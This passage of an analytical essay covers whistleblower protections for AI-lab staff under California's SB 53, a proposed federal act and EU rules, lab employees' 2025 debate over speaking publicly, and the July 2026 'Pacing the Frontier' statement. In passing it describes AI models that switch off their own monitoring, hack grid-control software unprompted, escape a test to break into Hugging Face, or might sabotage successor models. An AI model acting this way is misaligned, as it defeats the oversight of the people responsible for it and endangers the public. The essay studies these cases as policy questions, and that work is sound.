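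Anonymity may be hard to preserve, however. If only six people know about a failed test, the company can probably guess who reported it, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to find out. An employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore have no case under SB 53 if her manager identified her and dismissed her.

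If a company retaliates against an employee for reporting a concern, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. The court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues.

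The threat of a lawsuit matters much more than the state's own penalty for violating SB 53's staff protections. LawAI puts that penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the law. A large frontier developer takes in at least $500 million a year, or about $10,000 every ten minutes.

### Two examples

Suppose an engineer's job is to watch an unreleased model for dangerous behaviour. The model has twice switched off its monitoring while doing routine work inside the company. In a test, it also broke into a copy of the software that controls a regional electricity grid, without being told to. Her manager plans to give the model open internet access on Monday. She thinks the model could cause a blackout costing more than $1 billion, and sends the records to the attorney general.

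SB 53 very probably protects her. Her job makes her a covered employee, and she has evidence of a particular danger from a particular model. The law covers cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, and it protects reports to the attorney general. If the company dismissed her three weeks after her report, the timing would help her show that the report contributed to the dismissal. A quick court order could be especially valuable to someone whose shares vest every month.

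Small changes to these facts would weaken her legal position. If she expected $600 million in damage and no injuries, the danger would be too small to qualify. If she sent the records to a newspaper, SB 53 would not explicitly protect her, even with the internet access only days away. A colleague in sales who saw the same records would probably not be a covered employee.

The colleague would still have some protection under an older California law, which covers any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. That includes violations of SB 53, so he could report the company for failing to report a critical safety incident in time, publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk or ignoring its own safety plan. A company with a vague safety plan gives its staff less to report, because a vague plan is harder to violate.

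Suppose the engineer had instead posted that AI development was moving too fast and that every lab, including hers, should slow down. SB 53 would not protect her, because she would have identified no specific danger or breach of the law, and would have told the public instead of anyone on the list. Private employers in California can generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids, so she would need protection from another law.

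California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which could protect AI developers' staff who campaign for a safety bill, for example by signing a letter supporting it. Federal labour law also protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but the future of humanity is probably too broad a subject to count as a working condition.

### The federal bill and the European rules

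Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The table compares it with SB 53 and the European Union's rules.

| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report | Covered employees; any employee for lawbreaking, under older state law | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and others with a connection through work |
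| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | A breach of federal law, a security weakness that could allow theft of advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a serious danger | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with authority | Their employer and public authorities |
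| Going public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Protection in limited circumstances |

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The danger only has to be "substantial and specific", so the engineer who expected a $600 million blackout could report it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill for this reason and because it would cover more people.

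The bill does add a difficulty, because it covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not the danger alone. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that an employer could call almost any response, however superficial, appropriate. They want Congress to delete the phrase, and they are probably right, because an employee can often see a danger more easily than everything her company has done about it.

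An employee who won her case would get her job back, damages and twice her lost pay, but it isn't clear how courts would treat unvested shares. The employee in the earlier example would lose $100,000 in salary and $4 million in shares if her company dismissed her. Doubling only her salary would give her $200,000. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity and to forbid retaliation through an employee's visa.

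SB 53 is better than the federal bill in one respect, because it forbids a developer to make a contract that prevents a covered employee from giving a protected report. The federal bill would make such a contract unenforceable against her once she had reported, which may be too late. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March 2026 government report, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

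The federal bill has moved slowly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups had asked the committee responsible for the bill to support it. But in June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed no action since the bill went to that committee in May 2025. That same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft called the Great American AI Act contains its own version of the protections. None of these proposals had become law by late August. In October, members of the House introduced a separate bill to protect whistleblowers at any company the Federal Trade Commission oversees, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*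 (2026).

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protecting whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a person who has reasonable grounds to believe her report is true. She can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted properly in time, or if she has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the fourth request of the Right to Warn signatories. The directive covers breaches of law, not dangers as such, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored one might be breaking the law. The directive's main limit is that it works through the national laws of member states, so it offers little to an engineer in San Francisco, or in London, where Google DeepMind is based.

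### Company policies and use of the protections

A company can protect more disclosures than the law requires. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, including breaches that were neither illegal nor catastrophic, and promised not to retaliate. OpenAI said in 2024 that its policy covers legally protected disclosures, but this adds little if the law protects few disclosures. Companies can also rewrite their policies, and employees may find a policy harder to enforce than a statute.

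No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53's whistleblower protections in the law's first eleven months. This is weak evidence about whether the protections work, because a successful internal report would normally stay secret, and a report to the attorney general might too. Better evidence should be available from 2027, when the attorney general must start publishing anonymised yearly figures on reports from covered employees.

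Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over how he communicated with METR points to a weakness in SB 53, regardless of who was right about his dismissal. The law wouldn't protect a report to METR because METR isn't a government authority, even though an outside evaluator may understand a technical warning much better than a state lawyer would. It also doesn't protect METR's staff from a developer that cuts off their access.

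### Reports and opinions

All these laws protect people who report a danger or a breach of the law, but pressing for caution mostly means giving opinions. The staff who signed the September 2024 letter were arguing for a bill rather than revealing an incident, and SB 1047's own whistleblower section would not have protected them for signing. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms either.

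SB 53 is especially ill-suited to concerns about a race between companies, because the law is about danger from "the frontier developer's activities". An employee who thinks her own company is fairly careful has nothing to report about that company, even if the race is the largest risk.

There are good reasons for treating reports differently from opinions. The attorney general can investigate a model that has switched off its monitoring, but can do very little with an engineer's belief that progress is too fast. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, so even a specific warning may not lead to action. Employers also have a fair claim to some loyalty, since a company could hardly keep a head of public policy who regularly opposed its policies in public.

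That last argument is much weaker for an engineer who signs a letter about AI risk in her own name and reveals nothing confidential. A legislature could forbid companies to punish such statements, except those by people whose job is to speak for the company. The usual objection to broad whistleblower laws, that they endanger trade secrets, wouldn't apply. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a manager who disliked the letter could always find fault with the engineer's work, but SB 53 has the same problem and addresses it by making the company prove its reasons.

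## The 2025 dispute over speaking publicly or working from inside

In September 2025, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind argued on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, about whether employees who think the whole AI race is a mistake should say so publicly. Whistleblower laws don't help employees make that decision. Several lab employees wrote that they would support a global halt. Others agreed that the danger was serious but thought calling for a halt would achieve little and reduce their influence inside their companies.

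Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, had chosen to leave Google before speaking out. He had worked there for ten years when he resigned in the spring of 2023. He had not signed an open letter that March asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. He told *The New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He later explained that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. By his account, his own sense of obligation to his employer was enough to keep him quiet.

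Leaving was easier for Hinton than it would be for most researchers. He was 75, gave his age as another reason for retiring, and was famous enough for newspapers around the world to report his departure. A younger researcher would give up more by leaving and reach fewer people. Hinton was still speaking publicly in October 2025, when he signed a call to suspend development of AI that outperforms people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025).

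Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted people worried about AI to speak more bluntly wherever they worked. His nonprofit has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay from June 2025, he argued that if someone mentions extinction as though believing in it were embarrassing, listeners will find it embarrassing too. He drew on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which former national security officials had endorsed before publication. People who agree to endorse such a book aren't typical officials, so their response is only weak evidence that bluntness usually works.

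### What the post asked lab staff to do

The LessWrong argument began on 19 September, three days after the book came out. Ishual and Bagiński (2025) addressed *Safety researchers should take a public stance* to people who had joined frontier companies to make AI safer, but who thought the race was unacceptably likely to end in catastrophe and would prefer a ban on AGI. Ishual is the pseudonym of Samuel Buteau.

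They asked these people to tell the public that a saner world would agree not to build such dangerous AI until somebody knew how to do it safely. A blog post, a podcast or even a comment would do, as long as outsiders could understand it. They didn't count someone as having spoken out if her colleagues couldn't tell whether she preferred a ban to a race. Nobody had to resign, and an employee could say she would gladly stop if everyone else did but would otherwise try to help her company win.

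Ishual and Bagiński also asked staff with some influence to press their company to let people say such things without official retaliation, and to announce any refusal publicly. They asked everyone else in the AI safety community to praise those who joined labs and spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet.

Their main reason was that a coordinated halt would need common knowledge of support for it, which people build by speaking publicly. Their example was nuclear arms control, in which the United States kept its weapons while making clear that it would accept cuts on both sides. The two authors also worried that a company can gradually narrow a silent employee's choices until her only justification for staying is that someone worse would do the job if she left. They suggested that anyone considering such a job imagine having either quit with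 regret or settled in and pushed less hard than planned, and ask how surprising either outcome would be.

Buteau described telling friends who worked at labs that asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal than asking their own company to restrain itself, because a general rule doesn't help its rivals. The friends accepted the logic but expected their colleagues to react badly, and thought they might lose their jobs. His argument wouldn't persuade managers who see little danger or who expect to win.

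One commenter objected that the request to distrust silent employees would lead to peer pressure to make extreme statements. One of the post's authors replied that nobody should say anything they didn't believe, and that withholding respect from someone isn't a threat. Even so, if an employee has to support a ban to keep her friends, her support is weaker evidence of what she thinks.

### How people at the labs replied

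Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that it seemed "really bad" to him to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone knew how to stop it from killing everyone. He wished everyone could coordinate not to do it. He wrote that he had said this loudly before and was happy to repeat it.

Other commenters disagreed about how much Gao had conceded. Neel Nanda, who according to Robert Wiblin leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, thought the statement was much weaker than what the post had asked for, because people could agree with it even if they expected researchers to solve the safety problem in time or thought that labs in the real world should do nothing but race. Another commenter took Gao to mean that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so companies should stop racing now, even at substantial cost. A legislator couldn't have told from the statement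 whether Gao would support a particular bill. One of the post's authors suggested a clearer version, in which the employee would say that a coordinated stop would be better than the race, that she would support one, and that humanity might otherwise go extinct.

An OpenAI employee who was happy to make AI more capable opposed a pause, arguing that it would deprive people of AI's benefits and that computing power would accumulate in the meantime, so progress could jump once the pause ended. The employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the largest threat to humanity, but saw only a tiny chance that it would kill or disempower people in the next few decades, because it was a long way off and people would act to prevent it. The employee would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance, so a count of people who support "a ban" could include or exclude this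 employee.

One reply came from a researcher who worked on capabilities at Anthropic and called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless." The researcher was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement, but much less confident if it did not cover improvements to chips and algorithms. The researcher thought it would be even better to slow AI development by a factor of five to ten, with the option of a full pause.

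The researcher nevertheless thought that working on capabilities was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, but saw the resulting acceleration as a drawback. The researcher would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way and been prepared to act on it, but saw no such groups and didn't want to make a sacrifice while rivals kept racing.

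People who would quit only if enough others did can't find one another unless they say so. This is a strong argument for speaking publicly, though the researcher didn't make it. The researcher regularly expressed these views inside Anthropic and didn't feel socially penalized for it, but the intentions of colleagues there were not the ones in doubt.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has written that dozens of people do capabilities work there who wouldn't do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and that they are wrong to think it does more good than harm. Whether he is right depends on how much faster rivals move because Anthropic is at the frontier, and on what the company does with its influence. Neither side in these exchanges measured either factor.

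### What silence communicates to officials

Soares joined the discussion and argued that policymakers don't know whether the race and its dangers are real, partly because people at the labs rarely say that the world would be better off without the race. Officials hear that AI carries risks, which a company might also say to win a contract or a research grant. They seldom hear an employee ask the government to stop every company, including her own. Soares said that several elected officials had noticed this and wondered whether people at the labs meant what they said about the danger.

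One of the post's authors had been told something similar. When some politicians learn that experts fear extinction, they apparently ask whether those experts support stopping or just want more money for their own projects. These accounts are second-hand and come from people who want a halt, but they are plausible because most people judge a warning partly by whether the person giving it acts as if it were true.

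Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter, because Hinton already was, the chief executives weren't, and many safety researchers at the labs sincerely disagreed with a ban. Even if half of those researchers called for a ban, he thought, officials would still see experts contradicting each other. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked the world to shut down all AI developers.

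Soares accepted that it might be hard to get 50 people to speak out. He thought that if even 12 respected people at one company did, their colleagues would find the opinion more acceptable, and the head of a lab might eventually be able to say it too. In Granovetter's model, a dozen early speakers could have that effect if enough of their colleagues were waiting for about a dozen to speak, but not if most were waiting for a hundred or disagreed.

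Soft language can mislead officials as well. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei wrote about "autonomy" when he meant that AI might take over, and that this gave readers who didn't want to listen an excuse to ignore the warning. Mowshowitz also considered the 2023 pause letter a mistake, so it is possible to want insiders to describe the danger more frankly without wanting them to demand an immediate halt.

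### The case for working from inside

Nanda objected mainly that a ban was not remotely achievable politically, and that governments would probably carry it out badly if they tried. He also didn't think making AI safe was so hard that every plan short of a ban was doomed. If he was going to campaign for a policy, he wanted one with a better chance.

He thought that a public statement would probably either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or be noticed and annoy people at his company. He feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them about anything else. He believed this had already happened to some degree after safety staff left OpenAI and the attempt to remove Sam Altman failed. He was not worried about dismissal, which he thought would be foolish of a company because it would create a martyr.

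Nanda openly signed both the Right to Warn letter and the July 2026 statement, which asked for measures that he could regard as achievable. His willingness to sign them supports his claim that he disagreed with the post and wasn't simply avoiding trouble.

But a statement can have results other than the two he described. For example, officials might notice it while the employee's managers barely mind. Gao was still at OpenAI ten months later, when, according to Axios, he compared a coming explosion in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow down. He had kept his job, but he may still have lost influence there.

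Nanda preferred trying to change opinion inside the company. An employee could write a memo arguing for a halt and share it widely, or post convincing examples of frightening AI behaviour in popular staff channels. Capabilities researchers would see these, whereas most of them did not know what a typical safety colleague had said in public. He expected this approach to be very hard and to backfire if done badly, but to become easier as AI grew more alarming. Soares agreed that for a researcher with no public profile, an honest and courageous attempt to change the company's culture was probably even better than a public statement.

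A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind had once shared Nanda's view but now sided with Soares. At OpenAI, this person had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when they did not much care about keeping the job. In hindsight, there was often nothing specific to fear. The former employee suggested looking for things to say that a company could not punish without obviously acting unjustly, so that even being fired would do some good. This advice is harder to follow for employees who lack savings or whose visas depend on their jobs.

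The former employee also argued that quiet influence does little in the long run, because most people in an organisation watch one another instead of acting on their own opinions. The former employee's example was Washington, where years of discreet work on AI risk had mattered much less than the sudden change in opinion after ChatGPT appeared. Another commenter replied that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do, so the example is evidence that events change minds, rather than brave statements. The commenter thought a better example was the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but didn't know how much it had achieved.

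Some people objected mainly to the timing. One commenter had signed the 2023 pause letter and now thought it premature. The commenter argued that a pause is likely to be short, so it would be more useful later, when researchers have better evidence of misbehaviour and AI systems that can help with safety work. Calling for one too early might use up public support. One of the post's authors answered that insiders needn't decide when a pause should start. They could say now that they would support an international agreement, so that politicians could quote them when the time came. This seems right, but journalists may report such statements as calls for an immediate pause.

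### Interviews as a repeated game

Nanda explained that staff are careful when they speak to journalists or appear on podcasts because they need the company's permission. The company gives it to people it trusts not to cause a headline about what one of its safety researchers said, and anyone who causes one will not get permission again. Even one frank interview is hard to arrange, because communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and the host wants to interview other people from the company later. Nanda concluded that an employee should cooperate. He tried to say only true things and to avoid topics on which he could say nothing worthwhile within the limits.

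The reasoning is that of a repeated game, in which a player gives up a gain today to protect many later ones. Suppose a researcher could give twelve careful interviews, each of which does one unit of good, or one frank interview, after which her company withdraws permission. The frank interview is better only if it does more than 12 units of good. But if each careful interview also does 0.75 units of harm by leaving listeners with a false idea of what she thinks, the twelve are worth only 3 units, and a frank interview worth 4 would be better. If the harm were greater than the good, giving no interviews would be better than giving the careful ones.

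Soares thought the harm was large. He argued that most people who listen to safety researchers on podcasts hear a lot of optimism and none of the horror that should go with even a 5% chance of losing everything, so they conclude that the scientists have the problem under control. He wanted researchers to say, in a friendly aside at the start or end, that the situation was crazy and that stopping would be better. He wasn't asking for a two-hour denunciation of the industry, which he accepted that an employer could reasonably resent.

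Nanda acknowledged that people who assumed his recent podcast interview covered everything he thought might draw the wrong conclusions, and he was sad about that. But he said audiences should always assume that someone who represents a large company isn't speaking entirely freely. This is a weak defence, because listeners can't correct for an omission without knowing what it is. They might suppose that a safety researcher is hiding trade secrets, or exaggerating the danger to make the product sound powerful.

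Soares replied that if a company would withdraw permission over one polite aside, its safety researchers were giving it unearned credibility. Companies justify dangerous work partly by pointing to their safety research, so the people who do that research help keep the race respectable. He thought a researcher at such a company would probably do better to leave and tell the public why. He advised anyone who received a warning to contest it first, since the press office might have acted out of habit and senior managers might overrule it.

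Nanda thought this inferred too much from a press policy. The employees who approve interviews aren't the ones who decide how to train a model, and a researcher who has no success with the first group may have plenty with the second. He also doubted that the companies would lose their justification even if safety researchers resigned en masse. Much ordinary post-training consists of getting models to do what people want, which a company could easily present to politicians as safety work. He is probably right that a press office's caution is poor evidence about engineering decisions, but that doesn't answer the complaint that the interviews mislead people.

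### Joining a company while warning about it

Joe Carlsmith came close to doing what the post recommended when he joined Anthropic that November. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he left a job at a large charitable funder to help design Claude's character. He thought working there might be the best way for him to help. But he also wrote that the technology AI companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He worried that the job would distort his judgment and limit what he could say.

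Carlsmith published this essay before he started, so readers can compare it with what he says later. If he becomes more relaxed about the danger, they can ask what new evidence persuaded him. He was already known for writing about AI risk, and the company presumably knew his opinions when it hired him. A junior applicant who published the same essay might not get the job.

Other things may distort an insider's judgment more than money does. Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that he was biased in many ways, and listed his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, his reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. He thought the value of his shares contributed "a tiny tiny fraction". He has made a binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their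 equity. Such a pledge weakens the selfish motive to protect the share price but creates an unselfish one. Someone who gives $1 million on those terms sends $4 million to charity, so a fall in the share price could cost the causes she cares about more than it costs her.

### What evidence could settle

Nanda's guess of 50 depends on both how many lab employees want a halt and how many of them would say so publicly. An anonymous poll could measure the first number separately if it specified a policy, such as a verified international halt that included Chinese companies. The July 2026 statement doesn't test his guess because its more than 1,200 signatories called for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder notes.

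Researchers could also test whether insiders' support adds anything to Hinton's by showing legislative staff the same proposal with endorsements from outside scientists, current lab employees or chief executives, and comparing the responses. If the employees' endorsements made no difference, that would support Nanda's view of officials, though survey answers may not predict votes. Insiders do sometimes attract wide attention. Jacob Coxon's posts on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 reached more than 100 million people overnight (Fortune, 2026). An employee who states the same opinion but stays may attract far less attention.

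It is harder to find out what someone who stays loses by speaking publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, according to Fortune (2026). He is senior and his company's leaders say similar things, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior researcher at Google. Better evidence would come from comparing outspoken and quiet researchers of similar rank to see whose proposals managers adopted and whose teams got computing power over the next year.

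Claims of inside influence need a similar check. Before joining, a researcher could list the decisions she expects to change, give the list to a friend, and review it after a year. Alex Turner failed to change Google's Pentagon deal in 2026, which is evidence against quiet persuasion on a contract that senior managers wanted, but getting a better safety test adopted might be much easier.

Opinions about whether a halt is achievable can shift quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published early in 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". That July he signed the statement asking for tools to control AI's pace. He may not have changed his mind, since preparing to slow down is different from slowing down, and the summer's break-ins may have influenced him more than anything his staff said. Still, an employee who kept quiet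 in 2025 only because they thought a slowdown was politically impossible had good reason to reconsider a year later.

Part of the disagreement about interviews is factual too. Someone could play a safety researcher's interview to a few hundred people, ask them to guess how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and whether she would support a halt, and compare their guesses with her real answers. If the guesses were badly wrong, Soares and Nanda might still disagree about whether she should accept that in return for influence over how her company trains its models. Soares thinks that a researcher shouldn't help mislead the public about a danger this large, and Nanda thinks that she should do whatever reduces the danger most.

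## The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed it. Nanda had expected no more than 50 to call publicly for a halt, but the statement asked for much less than that. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder.

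### What the text asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* is seven sentences long. The signatories wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Their main worry was the automation of AI research, which the leading companies believe they could be close to achieving. Nobody can say how much this would speed up progress, but the signatories saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow too fast for people to understand or control the results.

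Automated research could matter so much because each AI model could help build the next one faster. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The next three models would take 12, 6 and 3 months, for a total of 21 months instead of 36. Real progress would probably speed up less, because experiments also need chips and time to run. The process has already begun. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, Axios reported. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, wrote beside his signature that the models did more of the work every month and that he wasn't sure where this would top out.

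The signatories also said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They admitted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to control the speed of frontier AI development as a whole. In effect, staff were conceding that their own employers might keep going even when it was dangerous.

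In the statement's last sentence, the signatories made their only request, asking the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control how fast automated AI development advances. This would build on existing work to monitor the release of new models.

They did not say what these tools would be. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, signed but commented that the idea needed much more clarity. A technical tool might be a way to check what a rival's data centre is doing. For example, if a developer reports its calculations in enough detail for them to be reproduced exactly, an inspector could rerun a sample to see whether the developer's chips were doing what it had declared. A governance tool might be an agreement about who decides when to slow down and what happens to a company that cheats.

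AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a more concrete measure, under which companies would do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. A new model then couldn't immediately speed up work on its successor, or sabotage that work if it turned out to be misaligned. The project would prefer a limit on risk itself, enforced by outside assessors, but thinks that would take more preparation.

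The statement's seven sentences contain no request for anyone to slow down now, but several headlines implied otherwise. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN's wire service, opened by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, described a request for tools as a request for regulation. Notebookcheck ran the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* but explained in the article that the signatories were explicitly not asking for a stop. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, described the request correctly.

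A reader who saw only the first of these headlines would have thought that every signatory supported slowing down now, even though some wanted only a plan.

### Who signed

The statement launched with 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the organisers had verified every signatory's identity. The total reached 1,293 by 30 July and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) compared the statement with other letters from that summer.

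The table combines the launch list in akrolsmir's copy with a slightly later count, which Andrew Trask compared with LinkedIn's employee numbers and thezvi reproduced.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Trask's count that evening | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
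| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |
| Others | 18 | – | – | – |

Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google's, and the real gap is probably wider. Trask divided Google's signatures by a figure close to the size of Google DeepMind, but some signers work elsewhere in Google, including a security officer for Google Cloud's media and entertainment customers.

The senior names are more impressive than the percentages. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Dario Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders also signed. At Google DeepMind, the signatories included Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had added their names by 30 July. This doesn't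 mean that senior staff are more worried than junior ones, since a campaign that recruits famous people first will end up with a top-heavy list.

Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, were missing from the launch list. Hassabis's absence is the hardest to interpret, because two weeks earlier he had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the government, to test models before release. Nobody on the list gave xAI or a Chinese company as an employer.

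Three signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also signed the new statement. So did Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had publicly criticised that letter for damaging trust between colleagues. The new statement contained no secrets and no accusations against any company, so it was much easier for someone with his objections to accept.

### What the signatories believed

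Seventy people left comments at launch. By a generous count, about ten of them wanted a slowdown soon. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" for the industry to try to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

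Others signed reluctantly. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he wanted governments to have a plan if they were going to try it anyway. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called pacing heavy-handed and said the world might never need it, but argued that nobody could safely invent it during a crisis. Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive.

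The signatories also disagreed about who would control any slowdown. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many proposals for a pause would put AI in too few hands, and wanted time to design a better one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusted governments with technology this powerful and opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders couldn't examine.

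They also disagreed about China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted America to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that Americans should work with it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

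Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to move more of its effort into safety, and wrote that slowing down did not mean a slower pace of research and development. By contrast, Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder to find.

The list is therefore good evidence that many people at rival companies want the option of slowing down, but it reveals little about when they would use it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement was striking in an industry full of bitter rivalries. An official who tried to turn the statement into an actual limit would soon find out how far the agreement went, since Moore and Thiessen, for example, might vote differently on the first treaty.

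### What signing cost

Most signatories at Anthropic probably risked very little by signing. On 4 June, according to Axios, the company had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and its chief executive's name was near the top of the list of signatories. After the statement was published, Anthropic wrote that it supported it and that its own research pointed to the same need.

OpenAI endorsed the statement too, in more distant terms. It wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might advance so quickly that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The next day Altman told reporters in Washington that his company had helped draft the statement. Axios first reported that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, while Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had helped. It is unclear whether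 the researchers were acting for the company, which would mean OpenAI helped write a petition that its own employees then signed, or for themselves, which would mean the company endorsed something its staff had written independently.

Google and Meta gave their staff no such cover. Google did not immediately respond to CNN's questions, and Meta declined to comment. On the day the statement appeared, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that spreading powerful AI widely would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. His signature is better evidence of conviction than Amodei's, because it put him at odds with his boss. Still, few companies would readily dismiss a chief scientist over a three-paragraph statement, and less famous Meta staff who signed by name had less protection.

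The anonymous signatures give some idea of how risky people thought signing was. On the launch list, more than a third of Google's signatories withheld their names, compared with about a fifth of those at Anthropic and OpenAI. This would make sense if staff feel safer when their leaders agree with them. But at Meta, where the chief executive openly disagreed, only ten of the 62 signatories were anonymous, though the most nervous people there may not have signed at all.

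Even at the two companies that endorsed the statement, well over 150 people wanted to stay anonymous. Some must have signed before they knew what their employer would do. Others may have feared a manager, a future employer or online abuse from strangers, or may have disliked publicity. A pseudonym doesn't always indicate fear. One OpenAI employee is listed as Roon, his name on social media, but says he signed with his real name and the organisers thought "Roon" was cooler.

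The organisers also made signing safer by publishing more than 800 names at once, so nobody had to wait for others to go first, as people do in the threshold model. OpenAI dismissed three of the signatories, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, that October, but probably not for signing, because hundreds of their colleagues had signed and OpenAI itself had endorsed the text.

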